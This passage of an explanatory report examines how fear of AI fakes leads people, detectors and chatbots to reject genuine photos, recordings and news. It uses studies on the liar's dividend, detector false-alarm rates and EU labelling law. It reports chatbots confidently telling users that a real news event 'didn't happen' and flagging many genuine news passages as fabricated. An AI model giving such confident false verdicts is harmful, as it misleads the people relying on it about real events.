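People also suspect real photographs when little is at stake. In August 2026 the Nielsen Norman Group, a firm that studies how people use websites, published a study in which 77 American adults viewed versions of a consulting firm's home page, three with AI-generated pictures and three with stock photographs. According to Pipeline Mag's *AI Images Only Lose Trust Once Someone Suspects They're Fake* (2026), an AI-written article, participants saw each version for ten seconds and rated how much they trusted the company, without being told where the pictures came from. Ratings for the two kinds of picture were statistically indistinguishable. Participants who suspected AI rated the site lower, even when the photograph was real, and one dismissed a photograph of real people as "fake/AI generated".

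The study is weak evidence for the size of this penalty. The Nielsen Norman Group did not report how many participants suspected AI or test the difference for significance. Most participants showed little interest in whether AI had made the pictures. As in the newsletter experiment by Adena and colleagues, people who already disliked the page may also have been more inclined to think its photograph was artificial.

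Many people mistake real photographs for AI images when researchers ask them directly. Kellogg Insight, a publication of Northwestern University's business school, describes an experiment in which participants correctly identified 76% of AI-generated images and 74% of real photographs. They rejected about a quarter of the real photographs even though they could tell the two apart moderately well and had no clear bias toward either answer (the averages correspond to a d′ of about 1.35 and a c close to zero).

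Some book reviewers allege, without being asked, that AI wrote the book. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) examined 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. A language model scored how strongly each review made this allegation and flagged 38 reviews (4.4%), though two of the 38 did not make it at all. The flagged share was 35.1% for books about generative AI, 5.7% for gardening books and 0.8% for American history books.

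An AI-written book is a fake only if the seller presents it as the work of a human author, which many of these reviewers suspected. Some had good grounds, since they reported authors who did not seem to exist or, in a colouring book, a figure with leaves growing out of its head. At least two others were certainly wrong, because the books they accused were published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Nobody knows whether the remaining accusations are true, and software that detects AI text is too unreliable to settle them.

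The reasons reviewers gave suggest that "AI-generated" has partly become a way of calling a book bad. Of the 36 reviews that made the accusation, 7 offered no evidence, and 15 mainly cited the prose style or shallow content. Among reviews that complained strongly about shallow content, 13.0% of those for books about AI or machine learning also blamed AI, compared with 4.4% of those for books about history, gardening or self-help. Books about AI may well contain more AI-written text, so reviewers could have been right more often about them. But the subject may also have made reviewers suspect AI, in which case someone who writes a shallow book about AI without using it is more likely to be falsely accused than someone who writes a shallow history book.

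Dibia found no sign that the accusations hurt sales. The accused books had a median position of 5.5 on their bestseller lists, compared with 7.0 for the others. However, the sample contained only bestsellers, so it would have missed any book that fell off the lists because of such reviews.

An author accused of using AI also has few ways to answer. Pipeline Mag describes an experiment by Yang, Liu and colleagues in which 276 people saw product pages with pictures labelled "AI-generated", labelled "human-generated" or not labelled. The "human-generated" label had no significant effect on how authentic the picture seemed. Simply saying that a person made something may therefore do little to remove suspicion, though a signed provenance record that people could check might do more.

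The table compares how often people doubted genuine items in these studies.

| Genuine item | People or reviews | Taken for fake or AI-made | What led people to give an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of Hemedti | 378 survey respondents | 47.4%, including the unsure | A survey question, after a campaign claiming he was dead |
| News photograph without a credit (Adena and colleagues) | British adults | 47.2% | A yes-or-no question after reading an article |
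| Real photographs (Kellogg Insight) | Participants in a detection test | 26% | The task of sorting real from AI-generated |
| Bestselling books (Dibia) | 863 critical reviews | At most 4.4% | Nothing; reviewers raised it themselves |

People who were asked about authenticity expressed doubt far more often than reviewers did unprompted. There was a similar gap between laboratory phishing tests and the emails staff reported at work. The gap is partly due to the question prompting doubt. But reviewers also leave out many of their doubts, so the true rate of unprompted suspicion lies between the rate in reviews and the rate among people who were asked.

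### The liar's dividend

If the public knows that recordings can be faked, a guilty person can call a real recording fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the benefit of this lie the liar's dividend. They argued that it grows as people learn more about deepfakes, so public warnings would increase it as a side effect. Such denials should work on voters who doubt real videos of politicians after being warned, as some did in the experiments by Ternovski and colleagues.

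The more often people falsely claim that genuine recordings of them are fake, the less a sensible listener should believe such a denial. Suppose that 10% of scandalous recordings are fake, and that everyone shown in a fake one says so. If half of the people shown in genuine recordings also say the recording is fake, a denial doubles the odds that it is, and the probability rises from 10% to about 18%. If all of them say so, a denial is no evidence either way, and the probability stays at 10%. False denials do the most harm to people whom a fake recording really has wronged.

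*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether politicians gain support by falsely dismissing real scandals as misinformation. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 Americans learned of a real scandal and then read the politician's false denial. Some denials stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and others called on supporters to rally against the politician's opponents. When participants had read about the scandal, both kinds of denial raised support for the politician more than an apology or silence did. When participants had watched a video of it, the denials mostly failed. The false claims did not lower general trust in the media.

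The difference between text and video makes sense because readers of a written report have to trust the journalist, whereas viewers of a video feel that they have seen the event themselves. Video's protection against denials may be shrinking, because AI-made video has improved greatly since the experiments. The researchers also measured support for the politician, but people can keep supporting a politician even if they accept that the scandal happened. Supporters may welcome any excuse, so a gain in support does not prove that the denial changed anyone's belief about the evidence.

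In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that opponents had used AI to fabricate a leaked audio recording of him and two other men, but investigators found that it was genuine. Mohamed analysed 105 of the most-liked comments under Ardol's statement and found that 91.4% rejected his claim, 2.9% were unsure and 1.9% accepted it. Many commenters argued that AI could not yet imitate overlapping voices, private jokes and local expressions. Some added that Ardol was not important enough for anyone to fake a recording of him.

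These commenters were right, but perhaps not because they could judge recordings. Mohamed also examined comments on a recording that really was AI-generated, in which the army's commander seemed to order attacks on civilians. Of 106 comments, 82.1% rejected the post, but only about a tenth of the reasons given involved AI or fabrication, while more than a third were attacks on the journalist who had shared the recording. Some commenters accepted the recording as real and defended the commander's orders.

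People thus seem to have judged both recordings by what they thought of the men involved. These commenters disliked Ardol and had no wish to excuse him, whereas many Sudanese badly wanted to believe that Hemedti was dead. If this holds elsewhere, the liar's dividend mostly benefits people with loyal supporters, and knowing about deepfakes in general matters less than having a motive to use that knowledge. The evidence is thin, though, because the most-liked comments over-represent views that are already popular, and a single researcher decided which comments counted as distrustful.

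People sometimes call genuine evidence fake even when it doesn't show or incriminate them. In March 2021, prosecutors in Pennsylvania accused a woman of making deepfakes to harass girls in her daughter's cheerleading squad. The best-known example was a video of one girl vaping. Experts doubted that the video was a deepfake, and the prosecutors later abandoned that claim, although a court convicted the woman of harassment for messages she had sent. By then, news organisations around the world had reported the case as a warning about deepfakes. The false alarm carried more weight because it came from the authorities, and the coverage may have taught audiences to expect deepfakes where there were none.

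AI chatbots and detection software, which people increasingly consult about such videos, also call some real images fake.

### Unanswered calls and trust in the news

People who stop communicating altogether may lose more than people who doubt single items, but it is even harder to tell whether distrust is the reason. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, health departments telephoned infected people to find out whom they might have exposed. Lash and colleagues (2021) studied this work in 14 parts of the United States and found that about two-thirds of infected people either could not be reached or named no contacts.

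Fear of scams probably explains some of these failures. In a July 2020 Pew Research Center survey, about eight in ten Americans said they generally did not answer calls from unknown numbers, but most of them said they would check a voicemail if the caller left one, which is a sensible precaution. If the message includes the health department's name and a number listed on its website, they can call back safely. Many of the people whom tracers failed to reach may have been at work or too ill to talk, and others may have answered but refused to name their friends. Two-thirds is therefore an upper limit on the harm from distrust in these calls, and the real share could be much lower.

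Surveys show that trust in the news has changed less than worry about fakes might suggest. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* for 2025, which covers 48 countries and regions, 58% of people said they were concerned about telling true from false in online news. Yet 40% said they trust most news most of the time, a figure that had been stable for three years while AI-generated images and warnings about them became much more common.

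Stable trust is some evidence against a general collapse, but these questions are too broad to rule out smaller losses. A person can trust most news and still reject a quarter of the real photographs in it. In experiments by Hoes and colleagues, people believed particular true claims a little less, although their trust in institutions mostly stayed the same. Other influences on trust, such as politics, could also have hidden a fall.

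Constant suspicion takes effort, even for people who always reach the right answer. Cuihua (Cindy) Shen, a communication researcher whose work UC Davis describes, points out that believing what we see used to save mental effort. She argues that default scepticism is inefficient because each person has to question every picture, while the problem is caused by platforms that spread low-quality content and may profit from it. She compares online information to a reservoir that a few polluters can spoil for everyone who drinks from it.

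Shen does not estimate how much time readers spend questioning images, but a rough calculation shows how it could add up. Someone who sees 300 images a day and spends ten seconds questioning each would use 50 minutes a day. Almost nobody does this; people are more likely to check only the few images that matter to them. That saves time but leaves them open to fakes they never thought to doubt. Shen's argument is therefore strongest as a case for moving the work of checking from readers to platforms.

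### Separating warnings from the spread of real fakes

The main weakness of all this evidence is that warnings about fakes and the fakes themselves have spread together, so a rise in distrust could come from either. A person who rejects a real photograph may remember a warning on the news, or may have been fooled by a fake the week before. Politics and dislike of a source, which mattered so much in Sudan, could also explain the distrust.

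Better fakes alone would justify a considerable loss of trust. Das reports in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* that American adults identify about 71% of AI images from early versions of Midjourney, but only 54% of those from models released since 2025. Suppose viewers still accept 74% of real photographs, as in the Northwestern experiment, and AI images passed off as photographs rise from 10% to 20% of what they see. The table shows how confident they should be in a picture that looks real to them.

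| Share of images that are fake | Fakes that viewers recognise | Justified confidence in an image that looks real |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71% | 96% |
| 10% | 54% | 94% |
| 20% | 54% | 87% |

A fall in belief in real photographs from 96% to 87% would be justified even if nobody had ever issued a warning. It is also larger than most of the losses that experiments have attributed to warnings, which were below about 5% of the scale. The shares of fakes in this example are invented, and nobody has good figures for the feeds that people really see. Without such figures, a survey that found a nine-point fall could not show that people had become too suspicious.

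Researchers could use a new EU law to test whether AI labels reduce belief in genuine images. According to Pipeline Mag, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required labels on realistic AI-generated images since 2 August 2026. Researchers could show the same genuine and fake images to people in EU countries and in similar countries elsewhere, before and after that date. Because fakes circulate both inside and outside the EU, comparing the two groups would largely cancel out their effect. A greater fall in belief in genuine images inside the EU would therefore suggest that the labels caused it.

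This study would work only with suitable surveys from before August 2026 and if companies did not introduce the same labels everywhere. To detect a fall of two percentage points from 74%, researchers would need roughly 15,000 independent judgements in each of the four samples. The study would also test labels on single items, which may affect people differently from general warnings.

A long field experiment could separate the two causes more directly. Researchers could recruit people who agree to use a modified news feed for several months and randomly assign them to four groups. Two groups would see regular warnings about fakes and two would not. Within each pair, one group would see few fakes and the other would see more, with corrections at the end. Comparing warned and unwarned people who saw the same number of fakes would show the effect of the warnings, and comparing the two groups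 within each pair would show the effect of the fakes.

The researchers would know how many fakes each feed contained, so they could also calculate how much doubt was justified and count only the excess as harm. They would have to track what people read, checked and ignored, as well as what they said they believed. Employers could run a simpler version by training a random half of their staff and recording how both halves respond to genuine emails over the following year.

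## How AI systems judge authenticity and how they should report doubt

Someone who can't tell whether a video is genuine can consult a detector, a provenance record, a platform's automatic label or a chatbot. These rely on different evidence and fail in different ways.

A detector is a program that checks an image, recording or text for traces left by AI. It returns a score for how likely it is that AI made or altered the item, and flags the item if the score passes a threshold. A correct flag shows that AI was involved, but doesn't show whether the item's content is true.

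A provenance record is data attached to a file that shows where the file came from. It may be a signed history in the industry-standard C2PA format or an invisible watermark such as Google's SynthID. An intact record is good evidence of origin, but LeeYouk notes that it does not show that the content is accurate. Often there is no record, because many genuine photographs never had one and screenshots don't preserve the signed history.

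Platforms' automatic labels depend heavily on these records. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), the audit in which platforms labelled only 61% of test uploads, used 17 realistic images and videos made with ten AI tools. Free software could find machine-readable signals in 15 of them. Instagram labelled 14 and X only 7. When the researchers downloaded the posts, most of the original signals were gone, though OpenAI's and Google's own tools could still recognise some files. The researchers uploaded no genuine photographs, so the test does not show how often platforms label those by mistake.

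A chatbot can combine visible clues, a caption, its general knowledge and sometimes search results. This makes it more flexible than a detector, but it can also mistake a gap in its knowledge for evidence that something did not happen.

### What a flag is worth

A detector's maker can truthfully call it "95% accurate" if it catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine items, but the share of its flags that are right depends on how common fakes are. Among 1,000 items, 50 of them fake, it will flag on average 47.5 fakes and 47.5 genuine items, so half its flags are right. If only 10 are fake, it will flag on average 9.5 fakes and 49.5 genuine items, so only about 16% of its flags are right.

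The same detector is much more reliable when it doesn't flag an item. When 5% of all items are fake, only about 3 in 1,000 unflagged items are fake.

Real detectors do far worse than this on disputed images. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images, most of them from news reports, fact-checks and related social media posts, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. It tested ten visual detectors, six language models adapted for image forensics, and eight general-purpose models like those behind chatbots. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published rates and count every AI image as fake, although a few came from openly disclosed uses such as advertising.

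| System | AI images caught | Genuine photographs flagged | Flags that are right if 5% are fake | Flags that are right if 1% are fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector in the example | 95% | 5% | 50% | 16% |
| Visual detectors, average | 27.6% | 11.6% | 11% | 2% |
| Forensic models, average | 38.7% | 17.8% | 10% | 2% |
| General-purpose models, average | 51.9% | 5.6% | 33% | 9% |
| FakeVLM, the forensic model with most false alarms | 66.5% | 49.5% | 7% | 1% |
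| Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best overall | 60.0% | 1.6% | 67% | 28% |

If 5% of images are fake, a flag from the average visual detector raises the chance that an image is fake to 11%, and a pass lowers it to about 4%, so neither result should change anyone's mind much. A flag from Gemini is much stronger evidence, although the estimate of its false-alarm rate comes from only ten photographs, and the rate could easily be half or double that elsewhere.

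Part of the general-purpose models' success came from clues outside the picture. When Yu and colleagues cropped 126 of the AI images to remove surrounding text and platform marks, the models' average hit rate on them fell by 12.8 percentage points. The drop was about 45 points for the 12 posts where cropping removed both a sign of AI generation and the text of the claim. One model identified a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire as fake partly because it had information that the sign had survived the wildfire. Such information helps with familiar events, but it could also lead a model to reject a genuine picture of something new and surprising.

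Almost every system did poorly on small edits. The collection includes 20 edited images with their originals, and for 17 of these pairs most systems accepted both versions. In one case, someone had removed two parked vehicles from a photograph to suggest that a fire hazard had been cleared, and no system correctly told the two versions apart. A small test by LeeYouk found the same weakness in another detector, which caught 73% of fully generated images but only 35% of edited ones. It wrongly flagged 3% of the genuine images in the generated-image set and 6% in the edited-image set.

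Developers who quote a detector's error rate need to say what kind of images it was measured on. One detector averaged 95% accuracy on eight image collections but scored 61% on a ninth, with genuine and AI images weighted equally. *Déjà VAE* (2026) likewise finds that a widely used benchmark overstates how well detectors work on images in circulation. It warns that journalists, moderators and forensic examiners use detectors, and that a false accusation can harm a real person.

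### Chatbots and recent news

Chatbots can be far too ready to call news text fake. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) asked four current models whether each of 975 news passages was fabricated. The models saw one passage at a time and had no access to a search engine. A fifth of the passages came from invented articles and the rest from genuine recent news. The models flagged 98% of the invented passages but also 46% of the genuine ones. The false-alarm rate ranged from 20% for GLM-5.3 Flash to 68% for Claude Sonnet 5. At these overall rates, if 5% of news passages were fabricated, only about one in ten flagged passages would be fabricated.

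Much of the problem is response bias. When Zhang and Stadie told the models that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, the models picked the right one 94% of the time. They could tell invented articles from genuine ones quite well, but a yes-or-no question led them to answer "fabricated" on too little evidence. The models had no information about events after their training, so genuine and invented reports could both describe something unfamiliar.

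ChatGPT made this mistake publicly in January 2026. *Fact-checking Donald Trump following U.S. attacks on Venezuela* (Jacobson and Ramirez Uribe, 2026) reported on 3 January that Donald Trump had announced that day that US forces had captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes a test by the magazine WIRED in which ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and stated that Maduro was still in power. According to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, ChatGPT blamed the supposed confusion on things like sensational headlines and "social media misinformation". Perplexity, a search service that advertises real-time answers, also replied that credible reporting did not support the story.

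Fact-checkers handled the same event much better. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* reports that the White House had confirmed the operation, but that viral photographs of Maduro under guard were forgeries. It cites an AI watermark in some of the images as evidence. ChatGPT's answer would have led a reader to reject the event as well as the photographs.

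Older tests show how much a model's judgement depends on the date of its information. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o's fact-checking accuracy fell from 70% on claims from before 2024 to 49% on claims from after its training. The later claims may have been harder for other reasons, and newer models have since overtaken GPT-4o. A search engine can supply the missing information, but only if the system uses it and finds the right reports, as Perplexity's answer shows.

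### How people respond to a machine's verdict

People seem to take these verdicts seriously. Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, asked 1,000 people to rate the accuracy of 21 political headlines. One of four groups saw a ChatGPT verdict beside each headline: "accurate", "somewhat accurate", "unverified" or "inaccurate". Average ratings fell in that order.

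The headlines themselves may explain part of this pattern, because those that ChatGPT called accurate were probably more plausible to begin with. Hoq and colleagues say that further analyses support an effect of the verdicts, but they do not show the results. They also do not separate true headlines from false ones, so the experiment shows that people may follow a chatbot but not whether it improves their judgement. Despite the paper's title, labels from Ground News, which classifies political bias in the news, raised average accuracy ratings slightly more than ChatGPT's verdicts did.

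In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them true and half false. Some participants also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, others saw fact-checks by human fact-checkers, and a control group saw neither. About half judged whether the headlines were accurate, and the rest decided whether to share them.

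ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It called only three of the 20 true headlines true and four false, and was unsure about the other 13. That model is long out of date, but people's reactions to each kind of verdict still matter.

When ChatGPT wrongly labeled a true headline false, belief in that headline fell by 12.75 percentage points. When it gave an uncertain verdict on a false headline, belief in that headline rose by 9.12 points. Overall, ChatGPT's fact-checks did not improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, whereas human fact-checks did, mainly by raising belief in true headlines by 15.63 points.

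The wording of uncertain verdicts may explain why they raised belief in false headlines. ChatGPT often wrote that a story was possible but that it had no information about whether it had happened, and readers could take "possible" as mild support. But the result comes from an unplanned analysis of only two false headlines, so it may reflect something peculiar to them. Uncertain verdicts did not significantly change belief in the 13 true headlines. Together, these results are weak evidence that admitting doubt does harm, and stronger evidence that "I'm unsure" does not reliably make people more careful.

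Showing readers how much of a text has been verified may help more than a general statement about AI. In *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 81 people read short texts about silk, matcha tea and quantum computing, some accurate and some containing invented facts. A text appeared alone, with a banner stating that AI had generated it, or beside a panel showing how many of its claims had been verified and from which sources. The table shows the average ratings, from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual).

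| | Accurate text | Text with invented facts |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | 5.78 | 6.28 |
| "AI-generated" banner | 6.70 | 5.04 |
| Panel of verified claims | 8.08 | 3.93 |

The panel lowered belief in invented text and raised belief in accurate text, but the researchers set it by hand so that it was always right. Differences in topic between conditions may also account for part of the gap. When Zhang and colleagues tested an automatic version of the score behind the panel, the area under its ROC curve was 0.54, barely better than guessing. The automatic version also gave lower scores to answers about recent events than to answers about established facts, so it would make genuine breaking news look doubtful.

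Giving people a detector's error rates may not be enough to make them cautious. LeeYouk showed 15 viewers a panel with a detector's result, its confidence and its measured accuracy. Twelve of them believed the system could identify AI content accurately. One viewer did not understand the test datasets named in the panel but still noted that the detector seemed "very confident". Another worried that it might label real content as AI-made. The study had no group that saw the result without error rates, so we can't tell whether the error rates made a difference.

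### Teaching persuasion techniques to people and models

If a claim is too new to check, a person or a model might still recognise its persuasion tactics. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tested this idea with both people and models. They first used a language model to list the tactics in 214,646 claims, in 51 languages, that fact-checkers had examined, and sorted the tactics into 13 groups. Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims, and appeals to fear in 30%.

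These figures do not show that the tactics indicate falsehood. Fact-checkers had rated more than three-quarters of the claims false or misleading, and the collection has no comparable sample of ordinary true statements, which may use the same tactics. Guo and colleagues therefore reminded some participants and models that a persuasion strategy does not by itself make a claim false.

The researchers first tested the briefing on models. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, simulated 50 Americans and rated how believable 280 claims were on a scale of 1 to 7. All the claims were about events after the model's training. GPT-4o had written the 240 false claims, and the 40 true ones came from news outlets and official sources. The researchers then repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives the discernment scores. The Gemini figures cover only the false claims about which the model reported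 having no reliable facts.

| Briefing | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Prompt to think about accuracy | 0.77 | 1.16 |
| Reminder only | 1.00 | – |
| Persuasion strategies only | 1.61 | 0.44 |
| Strategies and reminder | 2.06 | 1.96 |

Without the reminder, the briefing made Gemini's judgement worse. Its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its rating of false claims did not fall. With the reminder, its ratings of true claims rose and its ratings of false ones fell. GPT-4o-mini improved with or without the reminder. Adding the reminder raised its discernment score by a further 0.45 points, but the area under the ROC curve stayed at about 0.81 or 0.82. The reminder probably changed how GPT-4o-mini used the rating scale more than how well it could tell true from false.

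The briefing helped people much less. In an experiment with 749 American adults, those who received the strategies and the reminder scored 0.23 points higher on discernment than those who received no briefing, a difference that was not statistically significant. The area under the curve, a secondary result, rose from 0.76 to 0.80, which was only just significant. The discernment score rose by 0.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80) for claims about topics that participants found unfamiliar, but hardly changed for familiar topics.

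Belief in true claims was almost identical in all five groups, at 5.08 or 5.09, even among people who learned the strategies without the reminder. The evidence for the reminder therefore comes mainly from one model. The experiment's equivalence test ruled out only losses larger than 0.3 standard deviations, and Hoes and colleagues found smaller losses than that among Americans, but the nearly equal averages do not suggest a loss.

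Participants made little visible use of the briefing. When explaining their ratings of false claims, they named one of the strategies 4.1% of the time after the full briefing and 1.3% without it. About 15% of those assigned to a strategy briefing dropped out, compared with 8% in the other groups, so those who finished may have been more motivated. All the false claims were written by AI, so the results may not apply to false claims written by people.

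Guo and colleagues also tested whether the same knowledge could help a deceiver. When a model wrote false claims with guidance on the strategies, simulated readers rated them up to 0.26 points more believable. Briefing those readers lowered their ratings by 0.60 points on average, more than cancelling the gain. But this test contained only false claims, so the drop could reflect general distrust.

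### Advice on wording

Researchers have mostly tested labels, headlines and warnings, and hardly ever whole chatbot replies about whether something is genuine. Only some of the advice below therefore has direct support, and the rest is inferred from related experiments.

An AI system should treat where an item came from and whether what it shows is true as separate questions. Readers can confuse the two. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labeling an AI image lowered belief in true claims beside it. For news labels, Altay and Gilardi found that the negative effect disappeared when readers learned that AI had only polished or drafted the article. A chatbot might prevent the confusion by answering the two questions separately, as the fact-check on Maduro did, but this is an inference.

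When an AI system reports that an item has no provenance record, it should not imply that the item is fake. Zhang and colleagues warn that users may take "unverified" to mean "untrue". Suppose that 5% of videos are fake, and that viewers receive an intact record for 5% of the genuine videos and none of the fakes. A missing record then raises the chance that a video is fake from 5% to only about 5.2%. Rijsbosch and colleagues tested how often platforms lose such records, but the advice about wording is an inference. Likewise, a missing AI label does not show that an item is genuine.

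An AI system's reply about authenticity should name its evidence and say how often that evidence is wrong. The rates of false alarms and missed fakes both matter, but most users will not combine them with how common fakes are, so "about half of this detector's flags on clips like this are wrong" is probably clearer than "95% accurate". That share can be calculated from the error rates and the base rate, but the benefit of this wording is an inference. The error rates must come from similar material, since detectors that do well on standard collections can fail on images in circulation.

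Chatbots should confirm genuine items as well as flag fakes. Experiments support this more directly than any other point here. Human fact-checks helped mainly by raising belief in true headlines, and feedback that included real news reduced the distrust that *Bad News* caused. The panel of verified claims also raised belief in accurate text, at least when the panel was always right. Researchers still need to test confirmations from a chatbot that sometimes makes mistakes.

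When an AI system can't tell whether content is genuine, it should suggest a specific way to check, such as the official page where an announcement would appear. This recommendation is an inference, though a strong one, from a phishing experiment in which people who could ask for more information rarely did. For the same reason, a chatbot that can search should check before replying instead of telling the user to.

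Blanket disclaimers such as "AI can now create convincing fakes, so be careful" probably do more harm than good. In several experiments, similar general warnings lowered people's belief in genuine news and video. Those warnings came from sources other than chatbots, so applying the results to chatbots is an inference. If a system's instructions describe how misinformation persuades, the results for Gemini favour adding that an attempt to persuade does not prove content false. This addition has been tested on only two older models.

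Finally, a chatbot should explain why it is unsure. It can accurately say, "This would have happened after my information ends, and I haven't been able to search for it." If it says "that didn't happen", it denies an event it doesn't know about. "It's possible" is probably little better, judging by the uncertain verdicts in the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues. Nobody has compared these wordings directly, so this too is an inference.

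### Two replies to "Is this video real?"

Suppose a user finds a clip on social media in which a mayor tells residents to boil their tap water, and asks a chatbot whether it is real. The chatbot has the detector from the earlier example, and about 5% of such clips are fake. A poor reply would be:

> This video shows signs of AI generation (87% confidence) and has no content credentials. It may be fake. AI can now create convincing videos, so it's worth being careful about anything you see online.

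The percentage looks like the chance that the video is fake, but it is only the detector's score. The reply treats the missing record as a second piece of evidence, ends with a general warning and never addresses whether the water is safe. A resident who believed it might drink contaminated water. A better reply would be:

> The warning is real. The city published it on its website at 9.10 this morning, with the full recording. I can't tell whether your clip is an unaltered copy. My detector flagged it, but about half of its flags on clips like this are wrong. The clip has no record of its origin, which is common on social media. The version on the city's website is the safer source for details such as which districts are affected.

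This reply answers the urgent question first and expresses doubt only about the clip. If the search had found nothing, the chatbot could give the time of the search, explain that a new announcement might not have appeared yet, and advise the user to boil the water until the water company confirms or denies the warning. Taking this precaution for an hour takes little effort, so the user can start before knowing whether the video is genuine. No experiment has tested either reply.

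### Two objections

The first objection to confirming genuine items is that a chatbot may confirm a scam by mistake and reassure the person it targets. The best system that Yu and colleagues tested still accepted 40% of the AI images as genuine. A chatbot should therefore confirm a video only when independent evidence supports it, such as the original recording on an official website, and not because the video looks natural. If a message asks for money or a password, the chatbot should still suggest ringing a known number.

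If a chatbot often confirms that items are genuine, users could also become suspicious of items it doesn't confirm, much as labels on some items change how much people believe the unlabeled ones. The chatbot can reduce this risk by explaining why it found no confirmation, for example because a local story has attracted little coverage.

The other objection is that people ignore long caveats. Few employees at UC San Diego Health read the phishing training they were shown, and many readers in the newsletter experiment seem not to have noticed a one-line image credit. Someone who asks a chatbot a question is probably more attentive, but may still read only the first sentence. The reply should therefore begin with the conclusion and mention only the doubts that affect what the user should do. Error rates for every tool can go in a section that the user can choose to open.

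### What EU law requires and leaves open

EU law regulates the marking of AI-made content much more closely than judgments about whether content is AI-made. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, Article 50 of the AI Act imposes two relevant duties, both in force since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide generative AI systems must put machine-readable marks in everything the systems produce, and those who use AI to make a deepfake must visibly disclose that it is artificial. Systems already on the market had four more months to comply. People acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity are exempt, which may cover many of those who post deepfakes on social media.

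A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce serious risks, such as those to elections and public health. It lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one possible measure but does not make them compulsory. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that neither the act nor its public guidance specifies what a label should look like, which detection methods platforms should use or how they should handle mislabelled content. YouTube partly addresses mislabelling by letting creators remove labels that its internal detector applied, though not labels based on more reliable signals.

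The legal definition of a deepfake also combines origin and truth. It covers realistic AI-made content that would falsely appear "authentic or truthful". Under European Commission guidelines, "authentic" refers to an item's source and "truthful" to its accuracy. A visible label can therefore satisfy the law without showing whether the event took place. The labelling duties do not require anyone to mark genuine photographs or publish a detector's false-alarm rate. They apply to the company that generates a video and, if the video is a deepfake, to the person who publishes it. They do not apply to a chatbot that wrongly tells a user that someone else's genuine video is fake.
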